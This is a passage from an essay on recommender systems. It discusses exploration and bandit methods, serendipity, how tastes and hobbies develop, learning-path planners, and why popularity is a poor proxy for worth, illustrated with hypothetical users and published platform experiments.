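At the lower weight, the best of the ten possible lists replaces the new partner with Jupiter. At the higher weight, the best list also includes the tax lecture, which Ines has a 10 percent chance of liking. If the platform replaces novelty with serendipity in the formula, the list with Jupiter and the house tour scores highest at any weight. Unlike calibration, these terms can add subjects outside a person's existing interests.

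A platform can calculate all of this without asking Ines anything, so it can easily miss how much she valued a surprise. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) defines serendipity from the user's side, as a chance encounter with content that is both refreshing and enriching. Binst and Smets developed a questionnaire by interviewing 27 people who had just browsed services such as TikTok and Spotify, rewording the questions until people understood them as intended. Many earlier studies had borrowed a general scale for novelty, which can't distinguish a welcome surprise from something merely unfamiliar.

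Binst and Smets also distinguish what is new to a person from what is unusual for her. A gossip clip posted a minute ago is new to Ines, and the popularity formula rates it as highly novel, but it is exactly what she always watches. A new item of a familiar kind can still deepen a taste. In *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), an interview study, a listener who already liked new wave found a band from Belarus through Spotify's song radio, and he and his friends ended up going to new wave parties. Another participant bought shoes he would never have searched for and gradually came to like their style.

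Another weakness of the serendipity formula is that it relies on the platform's prediction of relevance. If the platform put Ines's chance of liking the Jupiter video at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the video's serendipity would fall from 0.40 to 0.08, below that of the divorce. The formula therefore finds only the pleasant surprises that the platform can already predict. To find others, the platform has to show items without knowing whether users will like them.

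### Exploration as a bandit problem

Mathematicians describe this as a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts. A coin spent on anything but the current favourite may be wasted, but a gambler who only plays the favourite never learns whether another machine pays more. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, use the standard measure of what a recommender loses in this way, called regret:

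Regret = the sum, over all recommendations, of (reward from the best item − reward from the item shown)

Suppose a gossip video is worth 0.6 to Ines. The platform estimates a one-in-four chance that an astronomy video is worth 0.9 to her and a three-in-four chance that it is worth 0.2. The expected value of astronomy is 0.375, so a system that always picks the apparent favourite never shows it. Showing one astronomy video loses 0.225 on average. If her reaction shows how much she values astronomy, the platform has a one-in-four chance of gaining 0.3 on every later recommendation, an average gain of 0.075. This makes up for the initial loss after three more videos. Real reactions are noisier, so a platform would need several trials, but the same reasoning applies.

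One common method adds a bonus for uncertainty. At Pinterest, where people save and browse images called pins, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, use a simple version:

Bonus = α ÷ √(1 + β × number of times the platform has shown the item)

α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a new pin gets a bonus of 0.10, a pin with 300 showings gets 0.05 and one with 9,900 gets 0.01. A new pin with a predicted value of 0.06 therefore scores 0.16 and ranks above an established pin with a predicted value of 0.12 and a bonus of 0.01, which scores 0.13. If the new pin's predicted value is still 0.06 after 300 showings, its score drops to 0.11 and it ranks below the established pin. Thompson sampling instead draws a random value for each item from its estimated range of plausible values and ranks items by the draws, so uncertain items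 sometimes rank first.

Pinterest's bonus depends on how often users as a whole have seen a pin. Su and colleagues call this item exploration, and distinguish it from user exploration, which introduces a person to content that is new to her. A new gossip clip would get the full bonus on Ines's feed, while a famous film about Saturn would get almost none, even if her feed had never shown her anything about planets. For user exploration, the platform would have to count how often it has shown her each subject.

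A recommender that promotes novelty and diversity would have to accept some loss of clicks. Readers in *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) consistently preferred articles that repeated what they had already seen over more novel and varied ones. Users also differ in how much exploration they benefit from. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines a user as saturated when more exploration no longer helps them, and points out that systems usually increase exploration until average results decline, when it may already have stopped helping many users.

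### Finding a taste or creating one

A standard bandit algorithm assumes that choosing an option doesn't change its expected reward. That assumption fits a taste the user already has but the platform hasn't detected. If Ines had loved astronomy since school but had never opened anything about it in this app, recommending a few good astronomy videos would reveal her interest.

It works badly for a new taste. Suppose that gossip is still worth 0.6 and the first astronomy video only 0.2, but that each further astronomy video is worth 0.1 more than the last, up to 0.9. The first four videos fall short of gossip by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 1.0. The fifth matches gossip, and by the tenth Ines has more than made up the loss. A platform that tried one video and measured her reaction perfectly would find that it was worth 0.2 and stop recommending astronomy.

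People can also come to like almost anything through repeated exposure, which is known as the mere-exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates this effect. In its model, a person's tastes move towards whatever the system recommends, even if they rate it poorly, and this alone can raise engagement. If Ines watches more astronomy after a month of seeing it daily, her viewing figures won't show whether the platform found a taste she already had, helped her develop one, or just made astronomy familiar.

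### What platforms have measured

Su and colleagues ran their experiments at Google, on a short-video platform with billions of users, presumably YouTube Shorts. In one, they reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. They divided both users and videos into separate groups, so that a video discovered in one group couldn't spread to the other. Over three months, about 50 percent more videos became popular in the group with the reserved slots, at every level of popularity from 10,000 positive reactions to 10 million.

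To test whether viewers benefit from a larger pool of successful videos, Google researchers hid random parts of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of "satisfied daily active users", whose satisfaction Google predicts from surveys, fell, and the loss grew over time. This is indirect evidence for exploration, since hiding videos is not quite the reverse of discovering them.

Su and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to Ines's case. For six weeks, a version of Thompson sampling ranked some users' videos. These users reacted positively to 1.25 percent more topics, and more of them were satisfied daily users. The researchers suggest that people were discovering new interests, but also that people on this platform like fresh videos. For someone who usually reacts positively to 80 topics, the increase is one extra topic, and a single like would be enough for that topic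 to count.

At Pinterest, Gudmundsson and colleagues showed a holdout group only pins created before the experiment began. Other users also got new pins, and Pinterest removed an equal amount of content at random to keep the two groups' pools the same size. Exploring new pins reduced engagement at first, but better retention later outweighed the loss. In North America, the gain in shopping sessions was more than five times the gain in other sessions, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from new products reaching people who were already shopping.

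Spotify looks further ahead when it recommends podcasts. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a score with two parts:

Score = probability that the listener discovers the show × expected days of listening to it in the next 60

A ranking can multiply a podcast's chance of discovery by the expected days of listening afterward. A podcast with a 10 percent chance and three expected days scores 0.3. One with a 4 percent chance and 12 expected days scores 0.48 and ranks higher, although fewer people will try it. Two live tests in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) compared this kind of ranking with ranking by immediate listening. *Impatient Bandits* treats the advantage of the long-term version as established and addresses new shows, which don't yet have 60 days of data. Its system uses early listening to estimate listening over the full period, and it showed large benefits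 in a live test.

Of these platform measures, only Spotify's tracks how a person engages with something after discovering it. The others measure consumption, satisfaction or visits across the whole service. But both 60 days of listening and a pattern of return visits can reflect habit as easily as a growing interest.

### Six weeks with an unfamiliar genre

*Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration* points out that people sometimes want a recommender to lead them towards a taste they don't yet have. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) followed Spotify users who tried this for six weeks. Each person chose one of 13 genres from a list that started with those furthest from their usual listening. Classical was the most popular choice. Of the participants, 338 completed at least two of the four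 sessions and 251 completed all four.

The system chose songs within the genre by a weighted score:

Song score = w × match with the person's taste + (1 − w) × how typical the song is of the genre

Liang and Willemsen randomly gave people a first playlist that was either close to their taste (w = 0.8) or closer to the genre's mainstream (w = 0.2). From the second session on, people set w themselves with a slider. The first playlist influenced their first slider setting, but this effect soon faded as they tried other settings.

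People who had picked a genre far from their usual taste found the typical playlist more satisfying and more helpful than the personalised one. An introduction adapted to a person's existing taste is therefore not always the best. If that holds for other subjects, Ines might do better with plain astronomy than with videos about actors who own telescopes.

By the start of the last session, participants' most-played Spotify tracks had moved towards the chosen genre by 0.034, on a scale where distances mostly lay between 0 and 1. This is a direct attempt to measure a change in taste, but the change is small and has several possible explanations. There was no control group. The study's playlists were in participants' Spotify accounts, and the researchers had asked participants to play them, so some of those songs may have become most-played tracks. The scale also covers only energy, positivity,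 danceability and how acoustic the music sounds, so someone exploring classical music who took up quiet folk songs would seem to have moved towards classical. Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they can't tell whether their tool caused the change.

The comparison between starting playlists is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to them. People who began with the typical playlist moved further towards the genre, but their playlist contained more typical songs to begin with, and nobody checked what they played after the study ended. The share who said they had played their playlist more than once fell from 86 percent for the first to 55 percent for the third, which one would not expect if they had developed a new passion for the genre.

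In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo sent 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks and measured their attitudes to the genre. Few of the participants had known or liked it much beforehand. Diverse recommendations made them more open to listening to it, and the researchers conclude that exposure may have long-term effects on attitudes. This is better evidence of lasting change than a count of plays, though people who are open to electronic music may still never choose to listen to it.

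### Why accurate recommendations may grow dull

Six or twelve weeks may be too short for a taste to form. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight gives the example of hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the top-selling music in America. Knight imagines an algorithm testing early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk. They would have needed to hear it many times before they liked it, so the algorithm would have recorded low engagement, correctly predicted that they wouldn't enjoy the next song, and stopped recommending it.

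Knight's "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026) assumes that enjoyment first rises and then falls as a style becomes more familiar. A curator that treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality therefore rates unfamiliar music as bad and fails to account for how its own repeated recommendations have made listeners enjoy good music less.

Suppose an excellent album is worth 8 out of 10 to a listener who has taken a break from it and 3 to one who hears it constantly, while a mediocre album is always worth 3. The curator plays the excellent album until its value drops to 3, tries the mediocre one, finds it no better, and goes back. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that Knight calls this pattern "straddling". The curator's predictions all come true because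 it never leaves the excellent album alone long enough to see it recover. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium and proves that such a curator's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero.

A second kind of curator in the model accounts for familiarity but plans only a short way ahead. It also explores too little, because the reward for introducing a new style comes after its planning horizon. This may be the more realistic problem, since platforms usually run tests for weeks or months.

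In both cases, moderate prediction errors can make listeners better off by playing overplayed music less often and unfamiliar music repeatedly. Too many errors make listeners worse off, because the recommendations then no longer reflect what is known about them. Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials but used no data from real listeners, since such a study would take decades. The results therefore depend on the assumed shape of the curve. That shape has support in psychology, but the right number of repetitions probably differs greatly between items such as a pop song and a telescope.

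Random errors would also introduce Ines to astronomy slowly. If five of her 100 daily recommendations were random picks from 1,000 subjects, she would see astronomy about once every 200 days, too rarely to become familiar with it. Knight's other suggestions seem more useful here. Platforms could judge recommendations over longer periods, track how familiar each person is with a style, and commit to more exploration than a short test would justify. For Ines, a platform could recommend a series of astronomy videos over several months and pause gossip at times during that period.

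### Exposure with help

Knight's model treats each encounter as adding to familiarity, whatever happens during it. In *Beyond Serendipity*, Moribe and Ushiama (2026) argue that exposure alone doesn't ensure that people will understand or appreciate unfamiliar things. In their system, a person chats with an artificial "peer", a language model with its own musical profile, and the two recommend songs to each other. Each explains its choices and responds to the other's, and a song is added to their shared playlist only if both approve.

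Fourteen people tried three versions of the system. One was a close peer that shared the person's main musical values but differed in neighbouring areas. Another was a distant peer that mostly liked another kind of music. The third was a baseline with no profile, which tended to go along with whatever the person suggested.

| Average rating straight after the session | Close peer | Distant peer | Baseline |
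|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that their interests had expanded | 5.21 | 4.64 | 4.43 |
| Valued the activity | 5.62 | 4.75 | 4.55 |

The close peer did significantly better than the baseline on both measures (p = 0.044 and 0.006), and the distant peer did not. The result for expanded interests is fragile because it comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

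The experiment tests the claim about exposure only indirectly. No group received unfamiliar songs without a conversation, so the results can't show how much the conversation added. They do show that a partner with definite tastes can be more useful than an agreeable one. Participants complained that they "felt no pushback" from the baseline. The distant peer did not come first on average, which suggests that strangeness wasn't what mattered most. But two participants rated it far above the others (one gave it 7, the close peer 5 and the baseline 1), so the best distance probably depends on the person.

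Introductions can also help. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) tested introductions to songs outside people's usual taste. Being absorbed in a story was the strongest predictor of becoming interested in the song. Learning something new about the artist or the music's social background had a weaker effect but was easier to bring about. The film about the grandmother might therefore do more to interest Ines than a list of facts about Jupiter's moons.

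Both studies measured interest at the time, which is only the first step towards a practised hobby. To test the claim properly, researchers would give two groups the same unfamiliar songs over several months, with introductions or a peer for only one group. They would then stop recommending the genre and check who was still playing it six months later.

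## From a recommendation to a practised hobby

People can come to love a genre of music just by listening to it, but nobody becomes a woodworker by watching videos alone. Many hobbies begin only when someone tries something, often badly. A recommender can help with these hobbies only if it sometimes gets people to leave the platform and try them.

### Serious and casual leisure

In *Citizen Science as Serious Leisure*, Stebbins (2023) divides free time into three forms. In serious leisure, an amateur, hobbyist or volunteer keeps up an activity that is substantial enough for them to go on gaining skill, knowledge and experience. Casual leisure is enjoyable straight away and takes little or no training. Project-based leisure is a single demanding undertaking, such as building a garden wall, that the person doesn't intend to turn into a hobby.

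Stebbins gives serious leisure six marks. The examples in this table are invented.

| Mark | In woodworking | What a video platform would record |
|---|---|---|
| Perseverance | Recutting a joint that doesn't fit | A gap in viewing |
| Effort to gain skill | Learning to saw along a line | Nothing |
| A career of stages | Moving from a first box to a chair | Perhaps a move to harder videos |
| Lasting benefits | A table the family eats at, and pride in having made it | Nothing, unless the maker posts it |
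| A social world | A club whose members share timber and advice | Comments and follows |
| Identification | Saying "I'm a woodworker" | Perhaps a line in a profile |

Ines is still at the casual stage by this definition, since Stebbins counts scanning the night sky with cheap binoculars as dabbling. But dabblers sometimes grow curious, start to read, and look for a club or an evening class, and this can lead to a commitment.

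In *A critique of serious leisure as theory*, Veal (2021) argues that people can do most activities either casually or seriously, so a continuum would describe leisure better than separate categories. He also points out that researchers have mostly studied serious leisure, although casual leisure makes up about 80 percent of leisure activity. Heo, Lee and colleagues, for instance, surveyed 459 athletes at two Senior Games, which are competitions for older adults. Those who showed more perseverance, effort and identification with their sport also reported more enjoyment and self-fulfilment. But this correlation is among people who already compete, so it can't show that competitors are better off than people who swim for fun. A platform therefore has no good grounds for pushing everyone towards serious leisure, though it does have reason to help people who want to pursue it.

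### Four phases of interest

Stebbins describes what a mature hobby looks like. Hidi and Renninger (2006), in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, describe how an interest grows:

1. In *triggered situational interest*, something catches a person's attention.
2. In *maintained situational interest*, the attention lasts or returns, usually with outside support.
3. In *emerging individual interest*, the person starts to seek out the subject and ask their own questions.
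4. In *well-developed individual interest*, the person keeps coming back to it over the long term, even when it is difficult.

An interest can fade in any phase, even the last, if nothing sustains it. Hidi and Renninger (2026) add in a later paper that fluctuations are normal, so a quiet month needn't mean that somebody has lost interest.

Researchers have tested the model less than its popularity suggests. Rotgans and Schmidt, in *Interest Development*, complain that it doesn't explain what triggers interest, what "maintaining" interest means or how long each phase lasts. In their own theory, interest is a need for knowledge that shrinks once the person has the answer, so nobody can maintain it, and a teacher has to arouse it again with a new problem.

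They tried this in primary school science lessons. In one four-week study, 187 ten-year-olds in Singapore got a new problem each week, such as whether friends entering a dark cave need a torch or can rely on their eyes adjusting. Repeatedly arousing the children's interest in the topic was associated with faster growth in their general interest in science. A second study, of 129 pupils in four classes, gave problems to only some of the classes, and interest grew only in those. With so few classes, other differences between them could explain some of this. The studies also relied on the children's own reports of their interest, and four weeks is a short time for a lasting interest to develop.

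### From a woodworking video to a bench

Daniel, a hypothetical office worker, is scrolling one evening when he sees a 40-second video of someone cutting a dovetail joint, in which wedge-shaped pieces lock two boards together at a corner. He watches it twice. The recommender may have selected the video under an exploration objective, but it could also have done so under an ordinary engagement objective, because platforms are good at finding things that surprise people.

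The two approaches differ in which video they recommend next. An engagement objective favours another equally striking clip, perhaps of a joint so intricate that Daniel would never attempt it. If Rotgans and Schmidt are right, a better second video would leave him with a question, such as why the joint holds when someone pulls on it.

Over the next few weeks Daniel watches a dozen more videos and starts thinking about making a box for his daughter's crayons. *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest* (Yan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this phase and concludes that people need repeated contact with the subject, a personal reason to care and tasks that are hard but manageable. A recommender could offer him a plan for a simple box that needs three tools and tell him which nearby workshop lends them. It should then stop recommending videos for the evening.

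Another video may even get in the way, because watching makes people feel more capable than they are. In six experiments with 2,225 people, *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) found that the more people watched a skill, the better they thought they could perform it. But they got no better at throwing darts, doing the moonwalk or playing an online game. The illusion shrank when people got a small taste of performing the skill themselves. Instructional videos can still be useful, since the participants watched without practising, while Daniel could pause a video at the bench and copy each step. But surveys that ask people whether they learned something may be unreliable, because Daniel would probably say yes after 12 videos even though he can't yet cut a joint.

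A normal value model can't recommend stopping, because it only ranks items and there is always another item. The rule Anwar and colleagues propose comes closer to doing so, because it also includes the value of what a person would do instead, which for Daniel might be an hour with a saw.

Daniel's first joint has gaps wide enough to fit a coin. He now has questions of his own, which marks the third phase, but Yan and colleagues note that an interest is still fragile at this point and that frustration can stall it. He needs help with one particular fault, perhaps from a video on sharpening a chisel. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* reports an experiment in which people who received external instructions were more likely to master difficult tasks than those left to their own aims, which also suggests that some direction helps at this stage.

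An engagement-based system would probably mistake Daniel's progress for a loss of interest. He is spending his evenings in the garage, so he watches fewer woodworking videos, and the system then shows him fewer of them. When he gets stuck and returns, his feed shows cookery videos instead. A system could avoid this by asking, "Did you try the box?" before it lowers its estimate of his interest.

A year later Daniel rents a bench at a shared workshop every Saturday and helps newcomers set up their saws. He hardly needs a recommender now, though even a mature interest benefits from occasionally meeting something new, such as a style of Japanese joinery he has never seen. On a platform that measures daily use, he looks like a lapsed user to win back with notifications.

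### Recommenders that plan a sequence

Daniel needed to learn sharpening before joints, but a sharpening video is unlikely to be the most appealing one on any given evening. Education researchers have built *learning-path recommenders*, which choose a whole sequence of topics instead of just the next item.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *EVOL*, give their system three inputs: an estimate of what a student already knows, based on past answers; the topics the student is supposed to master; and the length of the path. It then tries to maximise:

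Learning score = total gain on the target topics ÷ total room for improvement on them

Suppose a student has a 40 percent chance of correctly answering a question on fractions and a 60 percent chance of correctly answering one on percentages. If the path raises these to 70 and 80 percent, the gain is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the room for improvement was 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the score is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

There are about 10⁴⁵ possible paths through 20 of the 189 topics, too many to try them all, so Bang and colleagues use an evolutionary search. For each student in the training data, the search starts with 60 candidate paths, then keeps, combines and alters the better ones over 50 generations. The team then trains a network to imitate the best paths so that it can plan for new students without a search.

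On a mathematics dataset with 100 topics and paths of ten, this method scored 0.614, while picking the topic with the largest expected immediate gain at each step scored only 0.155. In a smaller sample of students, shuffling the recommended topics cut the score from 0.627 to 0.330, so the order matters as well as the selection. These results support planning ahead, but all the students' responses were simulated. The simulator is a model trained on real students' answers, and on this dataset it gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one only about 70 percent of the time. The method still outscored the other methods in other versions of the simulator, though scores fell.

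Simulators are standard in this field because records of past students can't directly validate a method for real online teaching. *GraphRAG-Induced Dual Knowledge Structure Graphs for Personalized Learning Path Recommendation* (2025) explains this limitation and uses a simulator for its own final test. In *IB-GRPO*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim for suitable difficulty, path length and variety as well as gains in test scores, but they also test on simulated learners.

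Schaffter, Bounekkar and Negre (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, propose a more general framework that could cover a craft. They treat the user as engineers treat a moving vehicle, with a current state, a target state and a cost for each way of getting from one to the other. In its simplest form:

Next state = A × current state + B × recommendation

A describes how the state changes on its own, for example through forgetting, and B describes what each resource adds. Suppose Daniel's skill is 0.20 at sawing and 0.10 at sharpening, he forgets 1 percent of each between steps, and a lesson adds 0.05 to sawing and 0.30 to sharpening. His new levels are 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.248 and 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.399. The system plans several steps ahead and offers a short list. After Daniel picks an item, the system plans again from his new state, so he doesn't have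 to choose the item it ranked first for the planning to work.

Schaffter and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, with 80 resources and a simulated learner. For simplicity, they also assume that using a resource gives the learner the skill it teaches. Kardas and O'Brien's experiments contradict that assumption for videos. A version for woodworkers would have to update Daniel's state from what he makes, perhaps using a photo of his latest joint, rather than from what he has watched.

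Somebody also has to choose the target. In *Influential Recommender System*, Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) let the platform choose it, for example to promote a new product. They show how the system could lead a fan of *The Matrix* to the romance *The Notebook* through James Cameron's films, from *The Terminator* to *Avatar* and *Titanic*. Within 20 steps, 14.2 percent of the paths in a music dataset and 25.9 percent in a film dataset reached the target. These modest figures depend on the user accepting every recommendation. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) warns that such methods may fail when users stray from the path, as Daniel surely would. The same mathematics could be used to lead him to a target he chose himself, which would give him a reason to stay on the path.

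### Does watching lead to doing?

Chess is the best-known case of people taking up a hobby after seeing it on a screen. After releasing *The Queen's Gambit*, a series about a chess prodigy, in October 2020, Netflix reported that Google searches for chess had doubled and that the number of new players on Chess.com had risen fivefold. According to Front Office Sports' *Chess Boom*, US sales of chess sets grew 87 percent, and Chess.com's daily sign-ups rose from around 6,000 to peaks above 30,000.

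These figures are better than viewing figures, because people sign up to a chess site to play. But they don't show how much of the surge the series caused. Front Office Sports' *Queen's Reign Continues* reports that Chess.com was already adding about a million users a month during the pandemic lockdowns, and that it added 2.8 million in November. Against that baseline, monthly sign-ups rose at most threefold, rather than fivefold. The baselines also conflict, since 6,000 sign-ups a day is fewer than 200,000 a month.

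The interest lasted. By January 2023 Chess.com had more than 10 million active players in a single day, according to Longreads' *How Chess.com Became the Wild West of the Streaming World* (2023). But popular chess streamers were also drawing people in by then, and the total doesn't show how many players started because of the series. Nor do the figures separate viewers who found it through Netflix's recommender from those who heard about it from a friend. Chess is also unusually easy to take up, because a viewer can start a free game on the same phone within a minute, while Daniel needs a saw, some wood and a place to work.

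A trial in education comes closer to testing a recommender. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (2022) describes a two-week randomised experiment in Freadom, an app for Indian children learning to read English. In one section of the app, one group got personalised story recommendations and the other got stories chosen by editors. The trial measured how much children used the app, which is a more meaningful outcome here than on a video platform because a child who reads a story is practising reading. *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (2023), a study of the same app, notes that each story ends with optional comprehension questions. Still, two weeks of app use can't show whether a child later picks up a book at home.

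None of these studies randomly assigned people to different recommendations and then counted what they practised away from the screen. Nor did any test whether recommendations help people finish an online course, take up a craft or join a club. These studies therefore leave untested the plausible claim that a recommender can lead people to practise a hobby.

### Measures that would count

A platform could run the missing trial. It would randomly assign people who have shown some interest in woodworking to an ordinary feed or to one that suggests projects, nearby workshops and times to stop. Six months later it would ask both groups what they had made and how many hours they had practised. These results are invented, with 25,000 people in each group:

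| Measure | Ordinary feed | Feed that encourages practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of woodworking video watched per person | 6 | 4 |
| People still practising after six months | 125 | 175 |
| Average hours practised by each of them | 30 | 40 |
| Practice hours per 100 people assigned | 15 | 28 |

The ordinary feed gets more watch time, but the other feed does almost twice as well on practice. The last row counts everyone assigned to a feed, including people who ignored it, because a feed could otherwise look good just by putting off everyone except the keenest.

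The groups have to be large because few people take up woodworking, whatever their feeds contain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 percent in the share who do, researchers would need about 23,000 people in each group. Most universities could not run a study that large, but a platform with a billion users easily could.

People can easily exaggerate how many hours they practise, and a feed that keeps reminding them to practise may also inflate the hours they report. With their permission, the platform could check a sample of these reports against finished objects, a simple skill test or workshop attendance. It should also stop the special recommendations for a few months and see who carries on, since a well-developed interest shouldn't depend on prompts. A personal agent that already tracks someone's projects might collect these reports with less effort.

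Practice hours could also become a bad target if a platform raised them with streaks and reminders that make people feel guilty. Some people want to build one bookcase and then stop, which is project-based leisure and a good result. Stebbins adds that even devoted amateurs can get all the fulfilment they expect from a pursuit and move on to another. The survey should therefore ask people who have stopped whether they still want to do woodworking, and count only those who do as failures.

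## Ranking by worth without ranking by popularity

The number of hours someone spends on a pursuit doesn't measure its worth. If Daniel gave up woodworking and spent his Saturdays copying out *War and Peace* by hand, a platform that counted hours would record the same success. To favour worthwhile pursuits, a recommender needs a proxy for worth, and most of the measures platforms already have reflect how many people like something.

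### What makes a pursuit worthwhile

In her philosophy lectures *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) uses the Tolstoy copyist to test the popular advice to find your passion. She thinks the advice is half right. In her view, a life gains meaning when a person loves something worthy of love and actively engages with it. The copyist loves a project that isn't worth the time he gives it. An assembly-line worker may do valuable work without caring about it. Someone who only admires astronomy from the sofa doesn't engage with it, so even with a perfect measure of worth, a feed would still have to get Ines outside.

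Wolf's main argument concerns Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and injected him with something that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would turn a terrible life into an exceptionally good one. Wolf disagrees, because the rolling achieves nothing. If Sisyphus finds it fulfilling, either he sees something in it that isn't there, or he can no longer notice how dull it is. Wolf's objection would also apply to a feed that could make people love whatever it showed them, even though its satisfaction scores would be perfect.

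She gives only hints about which projects have worth. Activities are more likely to have it if they are useful, or if they challenge people and develop their abilities, as running, playing the cello, cabinetmaking and baking pastry do. The time spent on an activity should be in proportion to its worth, so an occasional sudoku is fine. She has no theory of objective value that satisfies her and calls the lack of one an unsolved problem in philosophy.

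In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) find fault with one reason a designer might give for doing without such a theory, which is that people are better off when they get what they prefer. They argue that this justification requires a clear account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and they find that research on recommenders lacks one. The field instead appeals vaguely to old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

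They criticise the justification as researchers now give it, and propose a research programme to put recommenders on a sounder theory of welfare. Someone could accept their whole criticism and rank by reflective preferences instead of by objective worth. But Ines can reflect only on pursuits she has heard of, so a system that introduces new ones still has to decide which are worth introducing.

### Why popularity is a poor stand-in

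Popularity would be a good guide if it pooled the judgments of thousands of people who chose separately. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested what happens when people can see each other's choices. The researchers built a music website, Music Lab, and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers. Visitors saw a list of 48 songs by bands they didn't know. They could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

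Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds" that all started with zero downloads, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. Each song therefore had eight separate chances to become a hit.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the songs in the eight worlds appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, success was more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and it was harder to predict. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, across all 28 pairs. Inequality and unpredictability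 were both higher when the songs were ordered by popularity. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any level of success.

A song's place in the charts is some evidence of what people would choose for themselves, mixed with a good deal of luck, but it isn't by itself evidence of worth. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among independent listeners, which is also a kind of popularity. In a later experiment on the same kind of site, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the popularity chart for 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

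Feeds have a similar effect even when they don't display counts. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a person would choose to read it by about 40 percent. If a fifth of people would choose it at the top, about 13 percent would choose it lower down. People rated the post's quality about the same wherever it appeared, and few said that position had influenced them. Visible counts of votes and comments had no significant effect, perhaps because every post on that feed was already popular. A system that learns from clicks could easily rate posts as better just because it had ranked them higher.

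People can also manufacture popularity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2019 that people outside America, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy material that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

Wolf has a more basic objection. If one person's love of something doesn't make it valuable, it is hard to see why the love of five thousand people should. Whole societies have been wrong about art and morals.

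### Quality scores from paid raters

Most large platforms already use some measure of merit besides popularity. Cunningham and colleagues define a quality score as one that is the same for an item whoever views it, and for which a higher value is clearly better or clearly worse. Platforms add this score to the value model as one more weighted term.

Suppose raters give the post about Jupiter's moons 0.8 for quality and the post about the actor's divorce 0.2. Adding these ratings with a weight of 1 raises the astronomy post's score for Ines from 1.39 to 2.19 and the gossip post's from 1.84 to 2.04, so the astronomy post ranks first. The astronomy post gets the same 0.8 points for everyone else, including people with no interest in planets.

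Google pays raters to label search results according to written guidelines. Facebook has used professional raters who score content on how well it informs, connects and entertains. Raters can look at only a tiny fraction of posts, so platforms also train models to predict human labels. YouTube predicts which videos are sensationalist tabloid content, and LinkedIn predicts which posts share knowledge and advice.

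Whoever writes the raters' guidelines decides what counts as quality, and a model trained on the raters' labels then applies that view everywhere. Cheaper substitutes for raters can make popularity a factor again. Facebook has also scored pages by how much search traffic they receive and websites by how central they are in the web's network of links. A spammer's new site will score badly on both measures, but so will an excellent guide to the night sky that few people have found.

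### What happened when platforms used quality scores

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group.

Facebook ran the opposite experiment by giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. The biggest effects came from turning off the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

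In both cases, a test lasting a few weeks would have led the company to the wrong decision, even if it cared only about how much people used the service. Staff from other platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop also generally believed that many quality scores raise long-term retention. However, Cunningham and colleagues take the long-run results second-hand from books about the companies and don't say how large the later changes were.

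The results also concern penalising bad content, such as clickbait, ad farms and trashy videos. This requires agreement only about what is poor, which is much easier to get than agreement about what is excellent. A platform could remove every ad farm and still not know whether to recommend astronomy or woodworking. Higher retention shows that people came back, but not that the content was worthwhile, since Ines also comes back for gossip.

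### Editors and public broadcasters

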